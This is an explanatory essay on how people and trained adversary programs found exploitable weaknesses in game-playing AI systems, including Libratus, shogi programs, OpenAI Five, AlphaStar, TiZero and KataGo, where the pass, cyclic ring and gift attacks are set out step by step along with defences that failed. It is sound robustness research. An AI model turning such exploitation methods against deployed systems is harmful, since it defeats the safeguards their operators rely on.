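In January 2017 Kim and Les returned to the casino with Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay to play 120,000 hands over 20 days, with $200,000 in prize money. The university gave them records of each day's hands, and they spent the evenings looking for weaknesses. After six days they had reduced Libratus's lead to about $50,000 in play money. They then tried reraising with every hand, because they had reason to think one particular reraise size would work well. This failed badly, though Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky.

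Libratus won by $1,766,250 in play money, or 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, and beat all four players individually. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of winning by this much through luck is about 0.0002. The hands were only approximately independent because both sides changed their play during the match, but luck is still very unlikely to explain such a large margin over 120,000 hands.

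Kim said the professionals were "literally one step behind Libratus every day". Each apparent weakness had either never existed or disappeared once they started exploiting it. Some suspected the program was studying their individual styles. Sandholm explained that it was repairing its own strategy instead, so the repairs would work against any opponent.

No computer could fill every gap in advance, so the four professionals' search for profitable bets was useful in identifying the few gaps worth the computing time. They won little from a size they seldom used, but using it often raised its priority for that night's computing. The repetition that was supposed to make a gap profitable therefore lowered *p* in the pay-off condition.

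A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how little Libratus's opponents could earn from an unlisted bet size before the program was repaired. They played 6,000 hands a day and lost an average of about 88,000 chips a day. Suppose that the bet gained them half a big blind (50 chips) each time and that they could use it in a tenth of their hands. They would earn 600 × 50 = 30,000 chips a day, about a third of their average loss. If Libratus fixed the gap that night, they would need to find an equally good one every day just to keep their losses at two-thirds of that average.

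Nobody played the match without the overnight repairs, so their share of the margin is unknown. The solving during play probably mattered more. In tests against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition, the blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb, a difference small enough to be chance. With solving during play, Libratus won by 59 mbb when it used only bet sizes on its opponent's list and by 63 mbb when it could use others. Both figures have a margin of error of 28 mbb, so Libratus gained no measurable benefit from using sizes outside the list. Libratus chose its bets without regard to gaps in the opponent's list, while the professionals in 2015 had looked for the sizes that Claudico handled worst.

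Other programs soon removed the need to translate early bets. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that solves again at every decision, using a neural network to estimate the value of positions further ahead. Local best response lost more than 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack. But it had also lost to Lisý and Bowling's test program until they let it use more bet sizes, so its loss to DeepStack doesn't rule out a large weakness in that program. A method in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) also made it practical to solve from the early rounds onwards.

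### Evenly matched but not equally exploitable

The same split between results against ordinary opponents and results against a specialist appears in a game where players draw from decks of invented cards. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) compared ByteRL, the champion program, which does not look ahead, with a new program that samples cards the opponent might hold and searches through possible turns. With one setting, the new program won 50.5 per cent of its games against ByteRL.

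Rubin then trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each program. After training, the attacker won about 90 per cent of its games against ByteRL but only 62 per cent against the new program. The comparison is flawed because the new program had a list of the cards in its opponent's deck during the attack games but not during the even contest, so part of its resistance may come from that extra information. Even with searching, the new program was still quite exploitable, since the attacker won well over half of their games.

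A setting that did better against ByteRL, winning 56.6 per cent, lost more often to the attacker trained against it, at 69 per cent. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, greatly weakened programs in small poker games by removing some of their legal actions, but this changes the game instead of exploiting a strategy within it. Rubin's attack exploited a fixed strategy without changing the rules, so it is closer to the adversarial policies trained against Go programs.

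### Human play since Libratus

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, so adding more players to the table did not restore the human advantage. The professionals who lost to Libratus thought the experience had improved their play. Les said every human opponent would now seem easy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*. But Kim thought mixing as many bet sizes as Libratus did would be far too complicated for a person.

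Serious players now study with solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies for whatever bet sizes the user enters. The large poker sites forbid consulting one during a hand, so an honest opponent has to rely on memory, much like a chess player who has memorised computer analysis. Unusual bet sizes are therefore still useful against people. A player who has studied replies to bets of a third and three-quarters of the pot has to improvise when someone bets one and a half times the pot.

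## Weaknesses the public found in shogi, Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs

Four professionals looked for Libratus's weaknesses, and the program changed almost every night. Other developers have left a program unchanged while hundreds or thousands of people tried to beat it. Even without a computer to search for weaknesses, those people found some that a handful of expert games had not revealed.

### The 2015 shogi match

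Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can drop pieces they have captured onto almost any empty square as their own. From 2013, professionals played a yearly match of five games against five programs. They won one game, drew one and lost three in 2013, and won only one of the five in 2014. For the 2014 and 2015 matches, the programmers could not alter their programs after entering them, and the professionals received copies to practise on.

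A strange opening move alone had achieved little against shogi programs. In January 2012 the retired champion Kunio Yonenaga moved his king on his first turn to take the program Bonkras out of its opening book, and he lost. The professionals who played in 2015 had copies of the programs and could search for more specific weaknesses.

Takuya Nagase found a programming fault in Selene, his opponent in the second game. In shogi, a piece that reaches the far three rows may promote. A promoted bishop keeps its old moves and gains new ones, so players almost always promote it. Selene's programmer had left out the option of not promoting a bishop, rook or pawn, which saved the program from examining moves that were hardly ever useful. On 21 March 2015 Nagase captured a pawn with his bishop, giving check, and declined to promote. Selene could not process the move and replied as if its king were not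 in check, which is illegal, so it lost at once. Kindai University uses the position in lecture slides on game programming as an example of a legal move that programmers tend to forget.

Nagase had discovered the fault while practising, but he waited to use it until he believed he was winning anyway. Few people objected, because the move was legal, the fault was the programmer's, and Nagase had already outplayed the program.

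The fifth game caused much more argument. The match stood at 2–2 when Chikara Akutsu met AWAKE, the winner of the previous computer tournament. A few weeks earlier, AWAKE's developer and the organisers had offered a million yen to any member of the public who could beat the program, and an amateur had won with a trap. The player leaves a square open on his own side of the board, where AWAKE can drop a bishop that seems certain to promote. But the bishop cannot get back out, and the player eventually captures it for much less than it is worth. The capture lay too far ahead for AWAKE's search to find, which is the horizon effect that chess players had exploited in the 1990s.

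Akutsu set the same trap. AWAKE dropped its bishop on move 20 (shogi players count each side's moves separately), and its programmer, Ryoichi Kose, resigned after Akutsu's reply. The game lasted less than an hour. AWAKE could have played on, and a strong program can still cause trouble when it is a bishop down. But Kose had decided beforehand to resign if the program fell into the trap. He saw no point in competing to draw out a program's worst move, and he thought it reflected badly on a professional to win with a trick that an amateur had already shown.

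Akutsu admitted to mixed feelings because he wouldn't normally play that way, but he had chosen what he considered his best chance of winning. His defenders pointed out that the organisers had supplied the copies so that professionals could study their opponents, and that his team needed the win. Kose's supporters replied that Kose had known about the trap for weeks and that the rules forbade him to fix it. Both sides had a point. A match under those rules tests how well a professional can prepare for one fixed program, which is what Akutsu did. It is a much weaker test of who would win from an ordinary position, which many viewers had wanted to see.

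The professionals won the match 3–2, their first victory in the series, but it didn't reflect a lasting advantage. In 2017 the program Ponanza beat the reigning Meijin, one of the game's most prestigious titleholders, 2–0, and the official matches ended. The strongest programs now play mainly against one another. In the final league of their 2026 world championship, the side moving first scored 83.9 per cent, according to Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*. Eight programs took part, so the figure covers only 28 games, but it suggests that they can now turn a very small initial advantage into a win.

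### OpenAI's one-on-one bot

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and buys items to strengthen it. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along fixed lanes towards the enemy base, and towers defend the lanes. In 2017 OpenAI used self-play to train a program for a one-against-one version, which a player can win by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower.

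OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the company's program beat several leading professionals that August. One of them, Pajkatt, won one of his three games by buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand stores charges when an enemy uses abilities nearby, and its owner can spend them to regain health. Pajkatt lured the program into a fight that it would normally have won, then healed himself with the wand. The program was generally very good at judging fights, but it had never trained against an early wand because the developers had allowed only a few dozen sets of items in training.

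OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the list and trained the program further. By Thursday that week, it had learned to use its main attack from outside the opponent's field of vision. The developers hadn't known that an attack from there gives the opponent's wand no charge.

Sumail, a top one-on-one player, then lost to it 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI also set the program up at The International, the annual world championship, where visitors played more than 1,000 games and tried to win by any means. They found three reliable methods:

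- A player could get the enemy's creeps to chase him as soon as they appeared, then lead them around the map again and again. Dozens of creeps ended up following him, and the program's tower eventually fell.
- Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made a player much faster than the program at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, after which the player needed only one more.
- A very skilled player could kill the program at the start by landing three to five of his hero's blasts in quick succession.

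The first method took more patience than skill, and anyone who had watched it could copy it. It worked because the program had trained against copies of itself, and nothing in that training encouraged them to walk around the map with a crowd of creeps. Professionals also had little reason to try it in a serious match, but a visitor could try it because losing didn't matter.

OpenAI thought it could fix these problems the same way as the wand problem, but it moved on to the full game, where its researchers did not consider such tactics exploits. They expected five-player games to need a system that could cope with "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen".

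### Four days of open play against OpenAI Five

That system was OpenAI Five. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), it trained for ten months, playing 80 per cent of its games against the latest version of itself and 20 per cent against older ones. Its developers also randomised the heroes and items, so it met a wider range of situations than its usual play would have produced. It played a restricted game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once.

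People beat earlier versions of OpenAI Five. In August 2018, after Five had won the first two games of an exhibition, a live audience chose a deliberately bad set of heroes for it in the third. Five's network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 per cent (OpenAI, 2018), and it lost. The network had evaluated a bad position correctly, so the loss did not reveal a blind spot. Five also lost to professional teams at The International later that month.

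On 13 April 2019 a version of OpenAI Five with eight times as much training beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OG tried to exploit its weaknesses without success. Little could be learned from two games about what thousands of other people might try, so OpenAI opened Five to the public from 18 to 21 April. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known clever strategies could exploit the one-on-one bot and wanted to find out how far this was true of Five. It switched learning off, so everyone faced the same program.

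Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, predicted just before the trial that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, meaning a crude trick that Five couldn't handle. In the trial, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and Five won 7,215, or 99.4 per cent. That figure slightly overstates the program's strength, because people abandoned 3,140 of the games that Five won, some before play had properly begun. People won 42 of the 4,117 games they finished, or about 1 per cent.

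The first human win came after about six hours, in game 459, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes. Most winning players were very strong. GamesBeat counts 115 of them, with an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI had put the top 5 per cent of players at about 5,000.

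Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 victories, and one of them won ten games. The other 28 teams won 32 games between them, so they had only four repeat wins. (Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits three other teams with three wins in a row, which is slightly more than these totals allow.) Most winners may simply have had a good game, but the ten-game team almost certainly had a method.

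Players discussing their wins online mostly credited split pushing. They avoided large group fights, at which Five was extremely good, and sent heroes to attack undefended lanes while Five's heroes were elsewhere. Berner and colleagues had seen a similar weakness early in training, when Five relied entirely on early group fights and fell far behind if the other team avoided them. The final version was more flexible and, by their account, avoided fights when it was losing. A split-pushing team therefore still had to play very well for most of an hour, which few teams could do.

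Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. The results support his conclusion, at least for the four days people had. Irpan's forecast was half right, since somebody found a way to win repeatedly, but it wasn't easy to carry out.

The public's games against OpenAI Five added up to 10.7 years of play. Five had averaged about 250 years of self-play a day, so it played roughly that much in an hour of training. People still found a repeatable way to beat it that 45,000 years of self-play had not eliminated, presumably because they played differently from copies of Five.

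OpenAI retired Five after the trial and never published a repaired version. Berner and colleagues trained a second program from scratch, which won over 98 per cent of its games against Five. They didn't let the public play against it, so it is unknown whether the team that beat Five ten times could have beaten it too.

### MaNa and the drifting army

StarCraft II is a video game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the Polish professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0. He faced a different trained network, or agent, in each game, so a weakness he noticed in one might not exist in the next. Those agents could see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it.

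DeepMind then trained a new agent that had to use a camera, and MaNa played it live on 24 January 2019. He loaded two powerful ground units into a flying transport and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its whole army around, so MaNa picked the units up and flew them away. When the army left again, he brought them back. A human opponent would probably have left a few defenders behind or built a flying unit to chase the transport. AlphaStar kept marching its army back and forth, which gave MaNa time to build the force that won him the game.

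This was a single game, and the new agent had trained for only seven days. More training might have fixed the problem without changing the method. But MaNa could repeat the trick within the game, and AlphaStar could not learn from the first time.

### Training agents to find the weaknesses

DeepMind had already trained its December 2018 agents in a league, where they played against one another as well as themselves. For the version it published in October 2019, it gave most of the league's agents a different role. Berner and colleagues contrast this method with the simpler self-play used to train OpenAI Five. In ordinary self-play, an agent may learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an older one, so it can cycle through the same strategies.

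Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They spent about a third of their games on self-play. In most of the rest they met frozen copies of past players, and the league preferred opponents that they found difficult. If an agent beats a past player in a fraction *w* of their games, the league can choose that player with a probability proportional to

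(1 − *w*)^2.

If an agent beats three past players 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games against the three. If an old weakness returns, the agent's win rate falls against the players that exploit it, and it soon practises against them more often.

The other nine agents were exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses. Three *main exploiters* played against the current main agents. Each began as a network that imitated human players and trained until it beat its targets in more than 70 per cent of games or reached a time limit. The league then kept a frozen copy as a practice opponent for the main agents, and the exploiter restarted from the imitation network to look for new weaknesses. Six *league exploiters* played against frozen copies of all the agents in the league, which helped to find weaknesses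 that the whole league shared.

An exploiter could beat an unprepared main agent with an all-in early attack that any prepared opponent would repel, so it didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. Training a system on attacks against it is called adversarial training. Nine of the twelve agents were there to supply these attacks, and all twelve trained for 44 days.

In DeepMind's comparisons, main agents trained with exploiters were clearly stronger and harder to beat with unusual strategies than those trained without them. The final version used a camera and had limits on how fast it could act. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the game's European server, though the best humans could still beat it. DeepMind entered it anonymously, so opponents usually couldn't tell that they were facing AlphaStar or play it many times in a row. Its ranking is therefore good evidence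 of its strength against ordinary play, but weaker evidence of how it would have fared against a crowd like the one OpenAI invited. DeepMind did not stage a rematch to test whether MaNa's transport tactic still worked.

### Searching for bad situations in simulated football

An exploiter has to play whole games, and it may spend most of each game in situations that the target handles well. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations the target handles badly. Its target was TiZero, a strong program that had learned to play a simulated football game through self-play.

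MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. For each cell it stores the starting situation, including the players' positions, in which TiZero has done worst so far. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a stored situation and changes it slightly, for instance by moving the ball or some players.
2. It lets TiZero play on from there, and separately lets another program, the reference, take TiZero's place against the same opponent.
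3. It calculates the regret, which is the reference's average result minus TiZero's.
4. If the regret is higher than that of the situation stored in the cell, it keeps the new one instead.

If a reference scores in 60 per cent of attempts and TiZero scores in 20 per cent, the regret is 0.4. The comparison filters out situations that are hopeless for everybody, such as playing with the heroes that the audience chose for OpenAI Five. MADRID keeps a separate set of cells for each reference. Even some earlier, weaker versions of TiZero, used as references, did better than the finished program in some situations.

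The search found some elementary mistakes. TiZero sometimes scored own goals under no pressure, and in other situations its attackers ran offside. A spectator could have recognised either mistake immediately, but would have had to watch a great many matches to see one.

MADRID can place the players anywhere, but a real opponent has to get them there through play. A mistake in a situation that never arises in a match does not affect TiZero's results, so somebody still has to check which of the situations MADRID finds an opponent could bring about. Samvelyan used MADRID to diagnose TiZero, not to retrain it.

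### How long each weakness took to find and close

| Program and weakness | How long it took to find | Could one player repeat it? | When developers closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, unpromoted bishop | Practice with a copy, number of games unknown | Yes | Not before the match |
| AWAKE, trapped bishop | A short public challenge | Yes, if AWAKE dropped the bishop | Not before the match |
| One-on-one Dota bot, early wand | At most three games | Not tested | Within three days |
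| One-on-one Dota bot, visitors' three methods | Over 1,000 games in all | Yes, though one needed great skill | OpenAI moved on to the full game |
| OpenAI Five | 459 games to the first win | One team won ten games | OpenAI retired it |
| AlphaStar, transport attack | One game against that agent | Yes, within the game | Perhaps by October 2019, but nobody tested it publicly |

The number of games it took to find a weakness is a poor guide to how serious it was. Pajkatt needed at most three games because he is an expert who chose an unusual set of items, and MaNa noticed AlphaStar's problem while it was happening. The visitors to The International were much weaker on average and played far more games, but they found the method that was easiest to copy.

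A short expert match can miss a weakness that a crowd will find. If every team had the same chance of beating OpenAI Five, 42 in 7,257, OG would have had about a 1 per cent chance of winning at least one of its two games, and a team would have needed about 119 games for an even chance of a win. The assumption is certainly false, as OG were far better than the average visitor. It also implies only a 7 per cent chance that the first win would take as long as the 459 games it did. That win may have come late because stronger teams arrived later or because people learned from one another. GamesBeat reports that the Dota community worked together to catalogue Five's weaknesses.

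How soon a weakness was fixed depended more on the rules and the developers' plans than on technical difficulty. Selene's programmer only had to add some missing moves, and OpenAI had a fix for the wand within days. In the pay-off condition, freezing a program keeps *p* at 1 for a known weakness, even if the fix is simple. Kose knew for weeks about the trap that worked against AWAKE, but the program was frozen, so Kose could only decide when to resign.

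## Amateur wins against superhuman Go programs

Researchers trained a second program to look for weaknesses in Go programs, whereas the people who beat OpenAI Five found its weaknesses by playing against it. The second program learned a way of playing that beats some of the strongest Go programs but loses to weak amateurs. A strong amateur then studied its games and won with the same method, without a computer's help during play.

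Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes it off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe for good because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group is alive if it can avoid capture and dead if it can't. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. In the simplest form of scoring, players count their own stones plus the empty points that only they surround.

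In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game. On move 78 he wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre, a move to which AlphaGo's policy network had assigned a probability of about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo replied badly, and its estimate of its chances did not fall sharply until several moves later. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, told reporters that the loss would help his team identify weaknesses (Fortune, 2016). Later analysis suggested that AlphaGo had a good answer to the wedge. Lee's move was brilliant in that position, but it gave other players no method they could repeat. In 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

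### How KataGo chooses its moves

KataGo, the open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, trains its policy and value outputs through self-play. Its network also learns to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up training because even a lost game provides useful information. By mid-2022, KataGo's training had used more than 15,000 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor).

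During a game, KataGo builds up its search one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*V* + *α* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *V* is the average evaluation of the positions examined after that move, *P* is the probability that the policy output assigns to the move, and *α* is a constant. *N* is the number of positions examined so far from this point, and *n* is the number of those that follow the move. The second term steers the search towards moves that have a high *P* but have rarely been tried.

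Suppose that *α* is 1 and *N* is 10,000. An untried move with a probability of 0.3 gets a bonus of 30, so the search tries it at once. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.01, and the search may never try it. AlphaGo used a similar rule, which is probably why it was so poorly prepared for Lee's wedge.

The number of visits is the number of positions a program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, KataGo's mid-2022 network played like one of Europe's hundred best players, and that with 128 visits it played better than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on a fast home computer.

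### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues published their first attack on that network in November 2022. They adapted KataGo's own training method to train an adversary, a program that played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. They call this victim-play. If the adversary had also learned from KataGo's moves, it would have begun to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it.

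They also changed how the adversary looked ahead. In self-play, a program can model its opponent as a copy of itself. When the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it instead ran KataGo's network and sampled a move from the resulting probabilities. This took little computation but underestimated KataGo's strength, because it left out KataGo's own search. Simulating that search gave better predictions but multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

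The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost every game against a strong opponent. The researchers therefore trained it first against an old, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a later one whenever its win rate passed a set threshold. Once it could beat the newest version playing without search, they gave KataGo more and more search visits, up to 131,072 per move.

### The pass attack

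The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, after only 20 GPU-days of training. Its games went roughly as follows:

1. It secured one corner and let KataGo take the rest of the board.
2. It placed a few stones inside KataGo's area, where a human would consider them dead.
3. It passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game.

The computer rules used in these games remove a stone only if an algorithm can prove it is dead. Any empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to nobody, so the adversary's few stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counted in full. Two human players would agree to remove the dead stones, and KataGo would win easily.

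KataGo passed and lost in 247 of a sample of 250 games. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but one move later it had lost by an average of 86 points.

Some Go players objected that the attack exposed no real weakness because it worked only under computer rules. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) reply that KataGo trained under those rules more often than under any others, and that the weakness didn't show under human rules largely by luck. They concede that human players might have found it years earlier if it had won them games. The attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits, and a few lines of code that forbade harmful passes defeated it completely.

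### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It could no longer win by getting KataGo to pass, and it learned to capture a very large group instead. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White and KataGo used 1,600 visits:

1. The adversary opened so weakly that KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90 per cent before move 10.
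2. On move 20 it began a small square group in KataGo's area. By normal standards the group was dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edge and left the centre to KataGo.
3. KataGo's stones closed around the small group and joined up into a ring.
4. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside, over more than a hundred moves. KataGo was far ahead and left many of these moves unanswered.
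5. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player of a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and move 189 made the capture unavoidable.

The ring was so large that losing it reversed the result. In many of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. KataGo still lost 82 per cent of games with a million visits and 72 per cent with ten million. Those two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. The adversary used 600 visits. It had trained for 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers estimated was just under 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Some of the same researchers later put the share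 nearer 10 per cent, because they had revised their estimate of KataGo's training compute upwards.

More search did help KataGo. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and raised its search there from 1,600 visits to 500,000. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions, but with more search it found a winning move in eight. The adversary adjusted to how much its opponents searched. Against opponents with little search, the decisive mistake came about six moves before the ring could be captured, and against opponents with ten million visits, about eight. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move every time.

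Against other opponents, the adversary plays at a beginner's level. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also opened it to the public for a month on the KGS Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu. Kyu grades run from about 30, for a complete beginner, down to 1, and the stronger dan grades follow.

At one stage of the adversary's training, when it was winning by surrounding large groups with few liberties, an old version of KataGo did better against it than the new one. Pelrine thinks this was because the old version made more unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. He thinks it was no better at detecting the danger.

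### Why the network misjudges a ring

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines the information at a point only with that of its immediate neighbours. To judge a large group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone over many layers. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post, Wu suggests that the network learned to count liberties by passing running totals along the group, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

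This way of counting liberties works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, because every message reaches an end. If a line of stones has six liberties, the count reaches six at the far end and stops. In a ring with six liberties, the message returns to where it started and keeps going, so the count rises to 12 on the second lap and 18 on the third. A network with 40 blocks of layers could send a message round a ring of twenty stones at least twice. The ring then appears to have far more liberties than it does, and KataGo treats it as safe.

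A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn, and training did little to reward it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games.

The post's author doubted that this was the whole explanation, since KataGo solves other problems in which liberties lie inside a group. Wu answered that this supported his view, because the errors appeared only when the group closed into a ring. In many positions he could correct the evaluation by editing a few stones to break the ring, even when the tactics stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found the same by changing the colour of a single stone. They also compared the network's internal activity on such pairs of positions and found strong differences in a few channels of layer 26. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels.

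In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread from early 2023, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what the network had learned. Wu replied "Definitely it's not proven!" and made the case for it using these edited positions. He also recalled testing the Go programs Leela Zero, ELF and, he thought, MiniGo in 2020 or 2021, when the problem with rings first came to light. All misjudged rings in the same way.

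It is therefore only partly true that a computer found the weakness. Wu already knew that KataGo misjudged rings, but they were so rare that this seemed to matter little. Wang and colleagues didn't know about the problem when they trained their adversary. The adversary discovered how to make KataGo build a ring in nearly every game, and there is no record of anyone doing that before.

### Pelrine's games

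Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's game records. In early 2023 he tried it on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there. He won 14 of 15 games with no computer help during play. According to *Human games*, the team's collection of records, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

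Pelrine then gave the program a handicap of extra stones on the board before the game started, and won when it had three, five and nine. A top professional with a nine-stone start would beat any opponent virtually every time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

The post on superhuman programs puts Pelrine at about sixth dan amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. In its summary of his method, the player builds a small group in the program's territory, lets the program surround it, loosely surrounds the attackers in turn, and then starts filling their liberties. Wang and colleagues point out that the player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. According to the post, most readers couldn't follow this recipe because it takes strong general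 Go skills, but a 5-kyu player, well below Pelrine's level, reported a success on another server around the end of 2022.

The adversary was much less successful than Pelrine against other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, partly because its search still assumed that it was playing KataGo. Pelrine had learned an idea and could adapt it to each program he played. Other people have used the same idea to beat Sai and FineArt, a Chinese program whose code is private. An attacker can therefore practise on an open program and use what they learn against a closed one.

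### Three defences

Wu began to repair KataGo in mid-December 2022. He picked ring positions from the adversary's games, added variations by hand, and started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from them. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win a game against KataGo with even a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. It still won with rings, but formed them at the side of the board instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

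In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two other defences by training new adversaries against each.

**Training on chosen positions.** By December 2023 KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year, and a few tenths of a per cent of its games now started from them. A new adversary beat that month's network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, using a "gift attack" that needs no ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, as if it could capture one in return. That recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary has arranged the stones so that one of its dead groups then comes back to life. The mistake is hard to explain, because KataGo's network receives a marker for every move that superko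 makes illegal. KataGo largely avoided the mistake when it searched more.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and a newer ring attack. Another adversary still beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits by luring it into a larger, oblong ring.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from the 2022 network. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it trained on, with a moderate amount of search. But the last adversary, trained after the final defence, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

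The researchers also trained an adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds, using less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. It leaves many stones in atari and uses a shape called the bamboo joint. As *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains, this shape has two pairs of stones opposite each other with a two-point gap between them. If the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner plays on the other and stays connected, so the shape is usually strong. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring that includes such joints, then threatens to split them when the ring is short of liberties.

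The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original 2022 network beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

If convolutional layers caused the problem, a transformer might avoid it, because its layers can relate any two points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. By January 2024 it was roughly as strong as the best humans when given 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. After further training against the transformer, the ring adversary won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had not trained against any transformer, still won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits.

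| Program attacked | Date of network | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | June 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo | June 2022 | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, retrained | May 2023 | Ring moved to the side | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, retrained | December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, retrained | December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
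| KataGo, retrained | May 2024 | Oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | January 2024 | Last round's ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | January 2024 | Atari and bamboo joints | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | January 2024 | Ring with small inner groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a simple trend because each attacker had a different amount of training. The rise from 27 to 56 per cent between December 2023 and May 2024 may reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker KataGo. Still, each defence stopped the attacks it had trained on but not an attacker that could train afterwards. The attacker nearly always needed far less computing power than the program it beat.

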